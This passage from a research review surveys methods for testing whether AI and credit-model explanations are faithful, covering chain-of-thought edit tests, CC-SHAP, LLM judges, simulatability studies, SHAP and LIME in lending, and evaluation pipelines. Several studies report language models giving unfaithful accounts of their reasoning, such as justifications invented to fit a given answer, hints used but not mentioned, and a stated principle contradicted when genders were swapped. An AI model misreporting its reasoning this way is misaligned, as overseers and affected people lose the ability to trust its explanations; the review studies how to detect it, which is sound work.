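The other three tasks follow the same idea. In one counting question, the edited model treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so it still counts two fruits in the list "countertop, grape, kiwifruit". The analogy task uses questions that a model can answer by matching capitals or just by matching cities, and the last task's questions need several steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, the edit was a false statement in the prompt, and Zaman and Srivastava prepared the explanations in advance.

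They evaluated seven tests: Lanham and colleagues' four edits to the chain of thought, the inserted-word test, simulatability, and CC-SHAP. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, and it works for explanations written before or after the answer. Each table cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

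| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation first | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
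| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No test beat chance for both models on every task. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight cases, but it never exceeded 0.609. On facts, the filler test did well for Qwen but scored below chance for Gemma. No test was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, though with only 200 of these, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

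The scores near zero again come mostly from ties, because the simulatability and inserted-word tests give each explanation a coarse score. Zaman and Srivastava examined this by scoring the four chain-of-thought edits for Qwen with both a binary score, which records whether the answer changed, and a continuous score, which records how far its probability moved. The continuous score did better in all 16 comparisons. Diagnosticity truly improved for the filler test on facts, rising from 0.008 to 0.824, but for truncation on multi-step questions it rose from 0.060 to 0.490, which is about what an evaluator would get by breaking the ties at random.

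The benchmark also has problems. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured how likely each explanation was under the edited model. The faithful explanation in each pair should be the more likely one. It was in nearly all the pairs about facts, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on analogies may mean little.

Some of the tests also measure something different from what the benchmark rewards. Truncation and filler measure how much the answer depends on the text of the explanation. The Berlin copy can answer "No" without reading any explanation, so these two tests can give its accurate explanation a low score.

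### Wrong answers

Human labels provide another way to check the tests. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used 1,303 chains of thought from four models that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. They measured how often a test gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen unfaithful chain than to a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is again chance. One of the tests removes each step in turn and treats a small change in the answer's probability as a sign of unfaithfulness.

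| Test | All answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Number of steps that the earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Language model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, none of the automatic metrics was detectably better than chance. This matters because 69% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, or about 52% under an earlier version of the labels. Labeling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.696 overall, higher than any of the metrics, but this rule requires the answer key. The judge beat the rule without seeing the key, but it also did worse on wrong answers.

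The step-removal test rated arguments invented to fit a given answer as more faithful than real solutions. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, while an invented argument no longer supports its answer. The test therefore measures how much the answer depends on the text.

The labels are also open to objection because people can't observe a model's reasons. Their labels partly measure plausibility, and the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong. Angdembay and colleagues therefore made another set without human labels, using cases in which a model first got a problem wrong, then gave the right answer after a hint and didn't mention the hint. The step-removal test scored 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the faithful chains in this set all came from problems that the model had solved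 unaided, so it could easily solve them again with a step missing. The result fits the proposed explanation but doesn't independently prove it.

### Judges and planted errors

If language model judges do better than automatic metrics, the judges also need testing. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version. The judges assessed either that step with the text before it or the whole solution, and they also assessed the unaltered versions.

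| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: sound steps flagged | Whole solution: errors noticed | Whole solution: sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most errors in single steps, but it also flagged almost a third of the sound steps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps contain an error. DeepSeek would catch about 47 of them and wrongly flag about 281 sound steps, so only one flag in seven would be right. The model o4-mini would catch 46 and wrongly flag 99, so about one flag in three would be right.

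Judges that detected an error in a whole solution often identified the wrong step. They identified the exact step in between 55.8% (DeepSeek) and 68.0% (o4-mini) of solutions. They were also poor at detecting gaps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, the judges' average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4.

These errors are faults of logic, and an illogical explanation can still be faithful if the model reasoned badly and wrote down exactly what it did. *SIFT* (2026) proposes two requirements that test faithfulness judges more closely. The judge's verdict should stay the same when a change to the text doesn't affect its faithfulness, and it should flip when a change makes a faithful explanation unfaithful or the reverse.

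### Predicting what the model will do

A good explanation of a loan refusal should help someone predict the model's decision on a similar applicant. Evaluators measure this property, called *simulatability*, by comparing the accuracy of predictions made with and without the explanation.

In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 points depending on how the researchers had written the related questions. The explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, and the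 models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for human participants.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a larger benefit with language models as the predictors. They used pairs of real records, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two features, and measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieves:

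normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 points left before 100%, or 33%. This gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

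Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude models. The drop suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack, although the replacements still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

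Even that benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of how models behaved in more open-ended cases. The ordinary explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors. After training to explain themselves, the models gave confident, specific explanations that helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

The predictors can also ignore the explanation and do the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models could match a classifier's outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so the predictors must have made many of the same mistakes. Hiding the class names prevents this, but then an explanation can score well just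 by revealing them. When "surgeon" was replaced with "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation said only "surgeon", which gave no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation like this as a control.

### What the alternatives need

An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a case with a known answer. A linear model's weights are a correct explanation that anyone can read. For a more complex model, the evaluator can plant a shortcut in the training data, as Zhou and Shah did with their inserted sentences, or edit a fact, as in the Paris example. But an artificial fault may not resemble a natural one. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models an answer, told them to justify it, and compared the results with real solutions. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could distinguish the two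 in every model. But in the two models they examined further, these probes didn't detect the reasoning chains that people had labeled unfaithful. Probes trained on the unmentioned hints did somewhat better, at least for Llama.

Probes can also detect differences that the text doesn't reveal. One trained on Llama's activity separated honest wrong answers from unfaithful ones with a score of 0.67, where the automatic metrics had failed. For Qwen, a probe worked on correct answers instead, and neither model's probe transferred between correct and wrong answers. A probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Angdembay and colleagues pushed Llama's activity in the direction that the unfaithful examples shared. The strongest push changed 22% of answers, compared with 8% for a random direction, but the trial had only 51 examples.

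Agreement with human reasons is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is the least relevant to faithfulness because a model may not reason as people do. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual comparison with human reasons measures even plausibility well. Two people can give different valid reasons for calling the same post hate speech, and a doctor may reject a medical explanation that convinces a layperson.

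| Approach | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Repeated access to the model, and its weights for some tests | Whether a change affects the output as the explanation implies | The altered input can have effects of its own |
| Known answers | A model or dataset built for the purpose | Whether an explanation, or a test of explanations, is right | The artificial case may not resemble real ones |
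| Simulatability | Related inputs, and people or models to make predictions | Whether the explanation helps someone anticipate the model | Predictors can do the task without the explanation |
| Internal inspection | The model's weights | What information the network holds and, with interventions, uses | The results are hard to turn into reasons |
| Agreement with human reasons | Explanations or ratings from people | Plausibility | It favours the reasons people would give, whatever the model did |

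### Three doubtful assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind most tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them:

- **The model assumption:** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method therefore fails if it explains two such models differently.
- **The prediction assumption:** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Stability tests rely on this.
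- **The linearity assumption:** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Deletion tests rely on this.

Simple cases contradict all three assumptions. The Berlin and London copies contradict one because they give the same answer for different reasons. The two-bureau loan model contradicts the other two because a tiny change can switch which bureau determines the output, and because the bureaus' contributions aren't independent.

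Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models create further problems for these tests. A model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. Removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar for the model. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, and some models still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. A strange edited input can also make a model refuse to answer.

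Randomness is the easiest of these problems to handle, because an evaluator can run the model many times. Mayne and colleagues did this to measure how much randomness limits their scores. A predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

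Harmless edits can serve as random controls for sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model gives its original answer in 18 of 20 runs. It gives that answer in 17 of 20 runs after harmless edits of the same length, but in only 8 of 20 after the removal of the phrase that its explanation cites. Removing the phrase lowers the rate of the original answer by about 45 percentage points more than a harmless edit does. This estimate is rough with 20 runs, and more runs would reduce the uncertainty.

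If a model relies on its training rather than the input, that is partly a finding about the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that if a prediction stays the same without the words an explanation identifies as important, the explanation doesn't reflect the true basis of the prediction. Their claim is too strong, because another part of the input may be enough to support the same answer, as "Host" was when "Posting" was removed. Running the model on an empty input helps to show whether it is relying on its training or on another part of the input. If the answer stays the same, the model may not need the input at all.

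Strange inputs are harder to avoid. Real records, such as those Mayne and colleagues used, don't need odd edits, but they are available only for some tasks, and two real records usually differ in several ways at once.

These replies support the narrow behavioural claim that removing a particular phrase lowers the probability of a particular answer by more than trivial edits do. An evaluator needs the three assumptions only to go further and infer how the model reasoned.

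### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of written explanations measure only *self-consistency*, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and never examine its reasoning. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that agree, perhaps because it learned both from human text. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

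They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored at or near 0% or 100% on most of the chain-of-thought tests because its answers hardly changed in response to edits. It failed every test that requires the answer to change and passed almost every test that requires it to stay the same. If all these tests measured one property, their results should agree more closely.

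Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, goes a little further into the model. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer, and then how much it contributed to each word of the explanation. It averages the explanation's figures and compares the two lists:

CC-SHAP = cosine similarity(contributions to the answer, average contributions to the explanation)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the words "missed", "payments" and "Tuesday" contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to a loan refusal, but 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation. The score is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. It would be 1 if the two lists were the same, but the refusal relies mostly on "Tuesday" and the explanation mostly on "missed".

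CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example and varies little from run to run. It needs no specially written edits, but SHAP still hides parts of the input, so out-of-distribution inputs remain a problem. A faithful explanation can also draw on different input words than the answer does. For instance, a model that correctly writes "I ignored the applicant's name" has to use the name to say so. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency.

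Their objection is right about passed tests, but it understates what some failures show. If an evaluator inserts a hint and the answer repeatedly differs from the answer in runs without it, the hint caused the change. The test has then established a fact about the model rather than only comparing two statements. An explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, regardless of how the model produced it.

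Explanations can also be faithful without being self-consistent. A model that chooses at random between two options might describe its reasons correctly each time and still contradict itself from one run to the next. A single inconsistency is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pattern over many runs is much stronger evidence.

### Claims that a test can refute

A perturbation test can more easily refute a claim that a feature made no difference than a claim that it mattered. One reliable change in the output when the feature is altered is enough to refute the first claim. The second is harder to refute because the output may stay the same even if the feature mattered, since another feature may produce the same output once the evaluator removes the original.

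| Claim in the explanation | What a test can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Postcode had no effect" | Refute it, if changing only the postcode reliably changes the output | After a pass, other postcodes or combinations might still matter |
| "Only income and debt mattered" | Refute it, if the output changes while both stay the same | After a pass, an untested feature might still matter |
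| "The answer needs these written steps" | Refute it, if the model reliably gives the same answer without them | After a pass, the answer might depend on only one line |
| "Missed payments mattered" | Support it, if changing them alters the output more than the controls do | After a failure, another feature might be enough to keep the output the same |
| "The model reached its answer in this way" | Support it, or refute particular consequences of it | A different process might produce the same behaviour |

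More varied tests can rule out more of the alternatives in the last row. For example, asking whether Berlin is the capital of France distinguishes the Berlin copy from the London copy, while asking whether Paris is the capital doesn't. But two networks can give the same output for every input and still calculate it differently. Only evidence from inside the networks could show which calculation took place.

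## What have such tests found in credit and forecasting?

Lenders in the United States must tell applicants why they refused them credit, so a lender that gives an unfaithful explanation of its model's decision can break the law. Such an explanation can also hide errors in an applicant's credit file. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because the file wrongly lists a default on a student loan. The applicant can dispute the record if the lender cites the default, but has no reason to check it if the lender cites high card balances instead.

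FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that a nonprofit research centre developed with a group of banks, sets out the US rules as of April 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their "principal reasons" for refusing credit. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors that the lender or its model used, so "your score was too low" isn't enough. If a credit score played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered it. Regulators discourage lists of more than four or five reasons. Neither law prescribes a method for identifying these reasons or factors.

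With older regression models, a lender could read off the weight of each feature. Newer models can combine hundreds of features in ways that vary between applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that machine-learning models were already deciding credit applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week. Many lenders use SHAP or similar tools to explain these decisions.

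### A test without known answers

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested model explanation tools on real credit records in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Seven companies that sell these tools took part, and the researchers added open-source versions.

The researchers trained four models to predict serious credit card delinquency within two years. The two simple ones, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. The two complex ones, a set of boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a larger neural network, used 652 and predicted default better.

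The part on refusals used 3,000 applicants whose risk of default the XGBoost model put above 10%. The study treated them as refused, and each tool named four features as the reasons for each refusal. Five companies supplied one tool each, and the other four tools were open-source versions. Six of the nine used SHAP and three used LIME. Nobody knew the correct reasons, so the researchers could only compare the tools with one another and with controls.

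### Two tests of the reasons

The first test checks whether the model would also refuse a real applicant with similar values for the four named features. Suppose the tool attributes the refusal to missed payments, high card balances, a short credit history and many recent applications. If the model accepts someone with nearly the same values for all four, something else must have mattered in the original refusal. Like AXE, this test needs no altered inputs, but it can also favor a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses.

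In the second test, the researchers improved the four named features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They moved each numerical feature one standard deviation in the favourable direction, keeping it within the range found in the data. They then did the same with four random features, and with the four features most closely correlated with the named ones.

The table compares the three LIME tools with the four SHAP tools that named the features with the largest positive scores. The last two columns show how often a tool's features lowered the risk more than the controls did, by any margin.

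| Model and tools | Similar applicants accepted | Average change in predicted risk | Beat random features | Beat correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 56% | 56% |
| Complex models, random features | 33% | 0 points | – | – |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 100% | 100% |
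| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +1 point | – | – |

On complex models, the SHAP tools passed both tests, while LIME's reasons were often no better than random features. The choice of tool also mattered more for these models. The share of similar applicants accepted ranged from 3% for the best tool to 42% for the worst, compared with 3% to 21% for the logistic regression.

The two tests gave different results for the logistic regression. SHAP did better on similar applicants, while LIME did better on improved features. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME benefits because it also fits a linear formula. LIME may also benefit because the second test measures sensitivity, as LIME does, rather than contribution.

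Using SHAP didn't guarantee a good result. The other two SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. If a long credit history lowers an applicant's risk by nine points and two missed payments raise it by six, these tools list the long history as the first reason for refusal. On complex models, about a fifth of the similar applicants for these two tools were accepted. On the logistic regression, "improving" the features named by one of them raised the predicted risk by eight points. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the study can't show how much of LIME's poor performance came from LIME itself.

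### Why correlated features are a harder control

Random features are easy to beat in a model with hundreds of inputs. Suppose missed payments caused a refusal, and 20 of the model's 652 features describe missed payments. Four features chosen at random would include at least one of those 20 only about 12% of the time, so a tool that picked any four of those 20 would usually do better than the random choice.

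The correlated control might replace "mortgage payments 30 days late" with "mortgage payments 60 days late". To beat it, a tool has to find the specific features the model responds to, not just the right subject. But a tool can lose to this control without being wrong. If the model relies equally on both late-payment features, either one is a correct reason, and which one lowers the risk more is largely a matter of chance.

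The comparison may also favor SHAP. The researchers changed each tool's features in the directions that tool gave, but they used SHAP's directions for both controls. A LIME tool could therefore identify the right features, get a direction wrong, and do worse than a control whose features were changed in the right direction. This may help explain why changing LIME's features raised the predicted risk on complex models.

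On complex models, changing the four features chosen by even the best tool brought only 15% of refused applicants below the 10% limit. Some applicants started far above the limit, and four features are a small share of the 652. Changing a feature without changing those closely related to it also understates the importance of what they jointly describe.

### Grouping related features

Two tools can name different features and still mean much the same thing. The study therefore counted how many of the four reasons each pair of tools shared, first as exact features and then as broader categories. These are the averages for the complex models:

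| Comparison | Four SHAP tools | Three LIME tools |
|---|---|---|
| Exact features | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| 56 categories (product and type of information) | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| 14 categories (type of information) | 2.25 | 1.51 |
| 4 categories (product) | 3.10 | 2.41 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that accounting for feature families and correlations resolves most of the disagreement among the good tools. The table supports this only for the coarsest grouping. With 14 categories, the average number of mismatched reasons falls from 2.21 to 1.75, about a fifth. It falls by more than half with four categories, but when the only categories are "mortgage", "home-equity credit", "credit card" and "all loans", tools will often agree by chance. The LIME tools' agreement rises even more under this grouping, although their reasons were often poor.

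The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some of the SHAP tools' disagreement comes from having many similar features to choose from. With 14 categories, the tools agreed almost as much on complex models as they had on exact features in the logistic regression (2.25 against 2.38). The features they listed in the same position also had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. A good deal of disagreement still remains.

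### Group disparities and overall behaviour

The study also used tools to identify the ten features that contributed most to differences in predictions between Black or Hispanic applicants and white applicants. One test resampled the data until a named feature had the same distribution in both groups, then recalculated the *adverse impact ratio*, the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. For XGBoost, equalizing one named feature raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Tools that combined SHAP scores with a feature's link to race or ethnicity beat the random control 98% of the time. Three tools that used no importance scores beat it 19% of the time, much less often than a random choice should.

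Resampling also changes everything correlated with the chosen feature, so a large effect doesn't show that the model used that feature. A second test changed only the ten named features. For XGBoost, 68% of the feature sets narrowed the gap in average predicted risk, but only 4% improved the ratio of approval rates. A tool could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the test measured probabilities or decisions.

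To explain the models' overall behaviour, the tools identified the ten most important features across all applicants. Of the 16 feature sets from SHAP tools, 14 beat both the random and the correlated controls. The two that failed were both on XGBoost, where the other four SHAP sets passed, so a lender has to test its own version of SHAP on its own model.

### What the controls leave open

Blattner and colleagues stress that they can't say whether the identified features were the most important ones, because the study had no known answers to check them against. A tool can beat every control and still miss a better set of four features. Their models had also been revised much less than the ones lenders use, so the exact figures may not carry over to lenders' models.

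The data provider hid some feature names, so the researchers could not test the wording that applicants would read. A lender can find the right features but describe them too vaguely. For example, "credit problems" might be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone find an incorrect student-loan default.

The study also tested whether applicants could act on an explanation. It used tools to find changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. For XGBoost, the most successful tool got 98% of them accepted, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. So even a faithful list of four reasons may not give an applicant a workable plan for getting a loan.

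### Testing advice in 2026

The April 2026 framework focuses more on the whole process from model to notice. It advises lenders to choose an explanation method that suits their type of model, and warns against fitting a simpler substitute and explaining that instead. Lenders also have to choose whom to compare a refused applicant with. Many use approved applicants, since the notice has to explain why this person was refused.

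Grouping can change which reasons appear. In FinRegLab's example, an applicant's four highest SHAP scores (0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15) all concern late card payments, so without grouping the notice would list four versions of one reason. Adding the scores within each group gives 0.70 for late card payments, 0.20 for heavy use of available credit, and 0.10 each for unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. Under the framework, correlation alone doesn't justify putting two features in one group.

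The framework suggests adapting the 2023 method to these groups and running the test before release and periodically afterwards. For each refused applicant and each reason, the lender changes the features behind that reason in ways that should lower the risk, starting from a randomly chosen applicant among the best ones. The lender then checks that the prediction moves in the expected direction and by a suitable amount.

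Changing a whole group of features avoids leaving correlated features unchanged, but it makes fair controls harder to build. Changing the 12 features covered by one reason will usually move the prediction more than changing the two covered by another, even if neither reason had much to do with the refusal. Each group therefore needs random and correlated controls with the same number of features.

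### Sales forecasts

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran a smaller test on a neural network that predicts grocery sales. The network forecasts 16 days of sales for one product in one shop from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. Kechyn drew 30 of the 174,685 product-and-shop series at random and ran deletion and insertion tests on each, comparing the attribution's order with a random order.

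| Test | Average advantage over random order | *p*-value | Range of averages over five seeds | Standard deviation between series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.00003 | 0.216 to 0.263 | 0.24 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.003 | 0.269 to 0.284 | 0.44 |

The attribution's order clearly beat random order on average. Each of the five seeds gave SHAP a different random background sample to use in place of missing input. They show that the result doesn't depend on one particular background sample, but the sample size is still 30 series, not 150. From the reported figures, the 95% interval is about 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.10 to 0.44 for insertion.

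Kechyn warns that the average doesn't apply to every series. If the results follow a bell curve, the attribution would do worse than random order on about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. A shop manager who wants to know why one forecast is high could be looking at one of those series.

It's also unclear whether the test supports the explanation method the paper proposes. That method scores whole groups of inputs, such as recent trend or promotions, and the scores add up exactly to the forecast. The test ranked individual input positions, and its dependence on a SHAP background suggests that the ranking came from SHAP scores instead.

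Random order is also a weak control for sales data. A rule that always ranked the most recent days first might beat it too, without using anything about how the network made a particular forecast. Comparing the attribution with that rule would be a harder test, much as correlated features were in the credit study.

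## How should the tests be built into an offline evaluation pipeline?

A research study tests an explanation method once, but a team that retrains its model every month has to repeat the tests for every version, keep the results comparable, and decide each time whether to release it.

### The procedure

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications, and every refused applicant gets a letter with the four features that have the highest SHAP scores. Before each release, the lender could take these steps:

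1. State the claim that the explanation makes to its user. The letter implies that these four features raised the applicant's predicted risk more than any others did, compared with approved applicants.
2. Name the faults that would matter. A wrong reason could keep an applicant from finding an error in their credit file. A badly scaled score would do no harm, because the letter doesn't include scores.
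3. Choose a perturbation for each fault. The letter's claim is about contributions, so the lender gives the named features values from approved applicants and checks that the predicted risk falls.
4. Fix the versions of the model, explainer, data, replacement rule and, for written explanations, the judge.
5. Choose enough test cases from each subgroup.
6. Run the same tests on random features and on deliberately bad explanations.
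7. Calculate an interval for each result.
8. Compare the results with those of the last release on the same cases.
9. Store the failing cases, with everything needed to run them again.

The claim determines which tests make sense. If the lender showed applicants a bar chart of the SHAP scores, their sizes would matter too, so the lender would need a test such as infidelity. If a chatbot presents its chain of thought as its working, the claim is that the answer follows from those steps, so the evaluator should edit the steps. If the chatbot only writes a short justification after its answer, the evaluator can insert a hint into the question and check whether the justification mentions it.

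Stored failures are useful for finding bugs, but rerunning only those cases gives a misleading score. Suppose 100 of 500 cases fail, 30 of them only because the explainer drew an unlucky random sample. If the lender reruns only those 100 on the next version, perhaps 15 of the 30 will pass by luck, which looks like an improvement. Some of the 400 passing cases would fail by bad luck, but the rerun leaves them out.

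### Fixing versions and settings

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-source toolkit for testing explanations. The toolkit had 27 tests, nine of them for faithfulness, while the three older libraries the paper compared it with had five in total. The project page now lists more than 35 tests.

An update to such a toolkit can change the test scores even if the model and the explainer stay the same. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 changed how the toolkit rescales attributions by default. The old default scaled positive and negative attributions separately, so 4 and −1 became 1 and −1. The new default divides every attribution by the largest, which gives 1 and −0.25. This can change the result of any test that uses the size of the attributions. A team that has to upgrade should therefore retest its last release with the new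 toolkit version before comparing releases.

A test's settings can also change its result. Quantus prints a warning with faithfulness correlation that the result probably depends on the replacement value, the number of features removed together and the number of runs. A Quantus tutorial compares three attribution methods on small photographs under hundreds of combinations of settings. Plain gradients scored highest of the three under one combination, and lowest after a switch to signed attributions and a different type of correlation. But both scores were close to zero (0.03 and −0.06), and the network was right on only 59.5% of the photographs, so much of the difference could be noise. According to Quantus' *User guidelines*, a poorly trained model makes such evaluations unreliable. The researchers who devised the tests also haven't checked the toolkit's versions, according to the same guidelines,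 which is a reason not to compare its scores directly with published ones.

For written explanations, the team also needs to keep the judge's version fixed, because changing the judge alone can change the acknowledgement rate substantially. If a company withdraws the language model used as the judge, the team can rescore the stored explanations from the last release with the new judge.

### Choosing cases and controls

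A random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 4% of applicants are under 21, a sample of 500 will include about 20 of them. A pass rate of 80% among 20 people has a standard error of nine points, so the true rate could easily be 65% or 95%. Sampling 250 from each age group lowers the standard error for applicants under 21 to 2.5 points.

The lender then has to weight each group by its real share of applicants when calculating the overall rate. Suppose explanations pass for 82% of older applicants and 55% of those under 21. The plain average over the 500 sampled cases is 68.5%, but the rate for all applicants is 0.96 × 82% + 0.04 × 55%, or about 81%. The lender should report the rate for young applicants alongside the overall rate, because the overall rate doesn't show that their letters are often wrong.

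Random controls show whether a high score is meaningful. Basu and Chakraborty compared two passing criteria for comprehensiveness when language models reason in steps: a raw score above 0.5, and a win rate above 55% against random removal. The criteria gave different results in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those the raw score passed while the win rate failed. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw score of 0.86 but a win rate of only 20%, because removing random steps did even more damage.

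Deliberately bad explanations check the test itself. The lender could use three kinds:

- The correct ranking in reverse, which should score worse than random features. If it doesn't, the code may have a sign error.
- The same four reasons for everyone, such as the features that matter most on average. If these score as well as the individual explanations, the test can't show that the letters describe individual applicants.
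- The reasons from another refused applicant's letter. These are as plausible as the real ones and come from the same explainer, so they are a harder control than random features.

### What the tests cost

Suppose the lender tests 500 explanations against 50 random controls each, under two replacement rules. The number of model calls is

calls = examples × [1 + (1 + controls) × rules] = 500 × (1 + 51 × 2) = 51,500

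The first 1 is the unaltered input. For each rule, the lender needs 51 altered inputs, one for the explanation and 50 for the controls. This calculation covers a single removal per explanation. A deletion curve with ten steps would need 500 × (1 + 51 × 2 × 10), or 510,500 calls.

Producing the explanations can take more model calls than testing them. If LIME uses 1,000 altered copies of each input, 500 explanations need 500,000 calls. Tests that alter only the input can share one stored set of explanations, but stability tests need a new explanation for every altered input, according to the Quantus documentation. With ten altered copies of each example, LIME would need another five million calls.

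These numbers are manageable for a small model. A test with 500 examples and 50 controls took Basu and Chakraborty about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one consumer graphics card, for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Models of 70 billion parameters or more would need either smaller samples or a rule for stopping once the result is clear, which Basu and Chakraborty haven't yet validated. The Quantus project reports that running many altered inputs together made its faithfulness tests 12 times as fast.

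The lender could divide the tests like this:

| When | What to run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| After every change to the code | 50 examples, 20 random controls, one replacement rule; reversed rankings; a linear model whose correct scores are known | 1,100 calls, plus the explanations |
| Before every release | The full test under two rules, by subgroup; stability; hint tests for written explanations | 51,500 calls, plus new explanations for the stability test and a judge for the hint tests |
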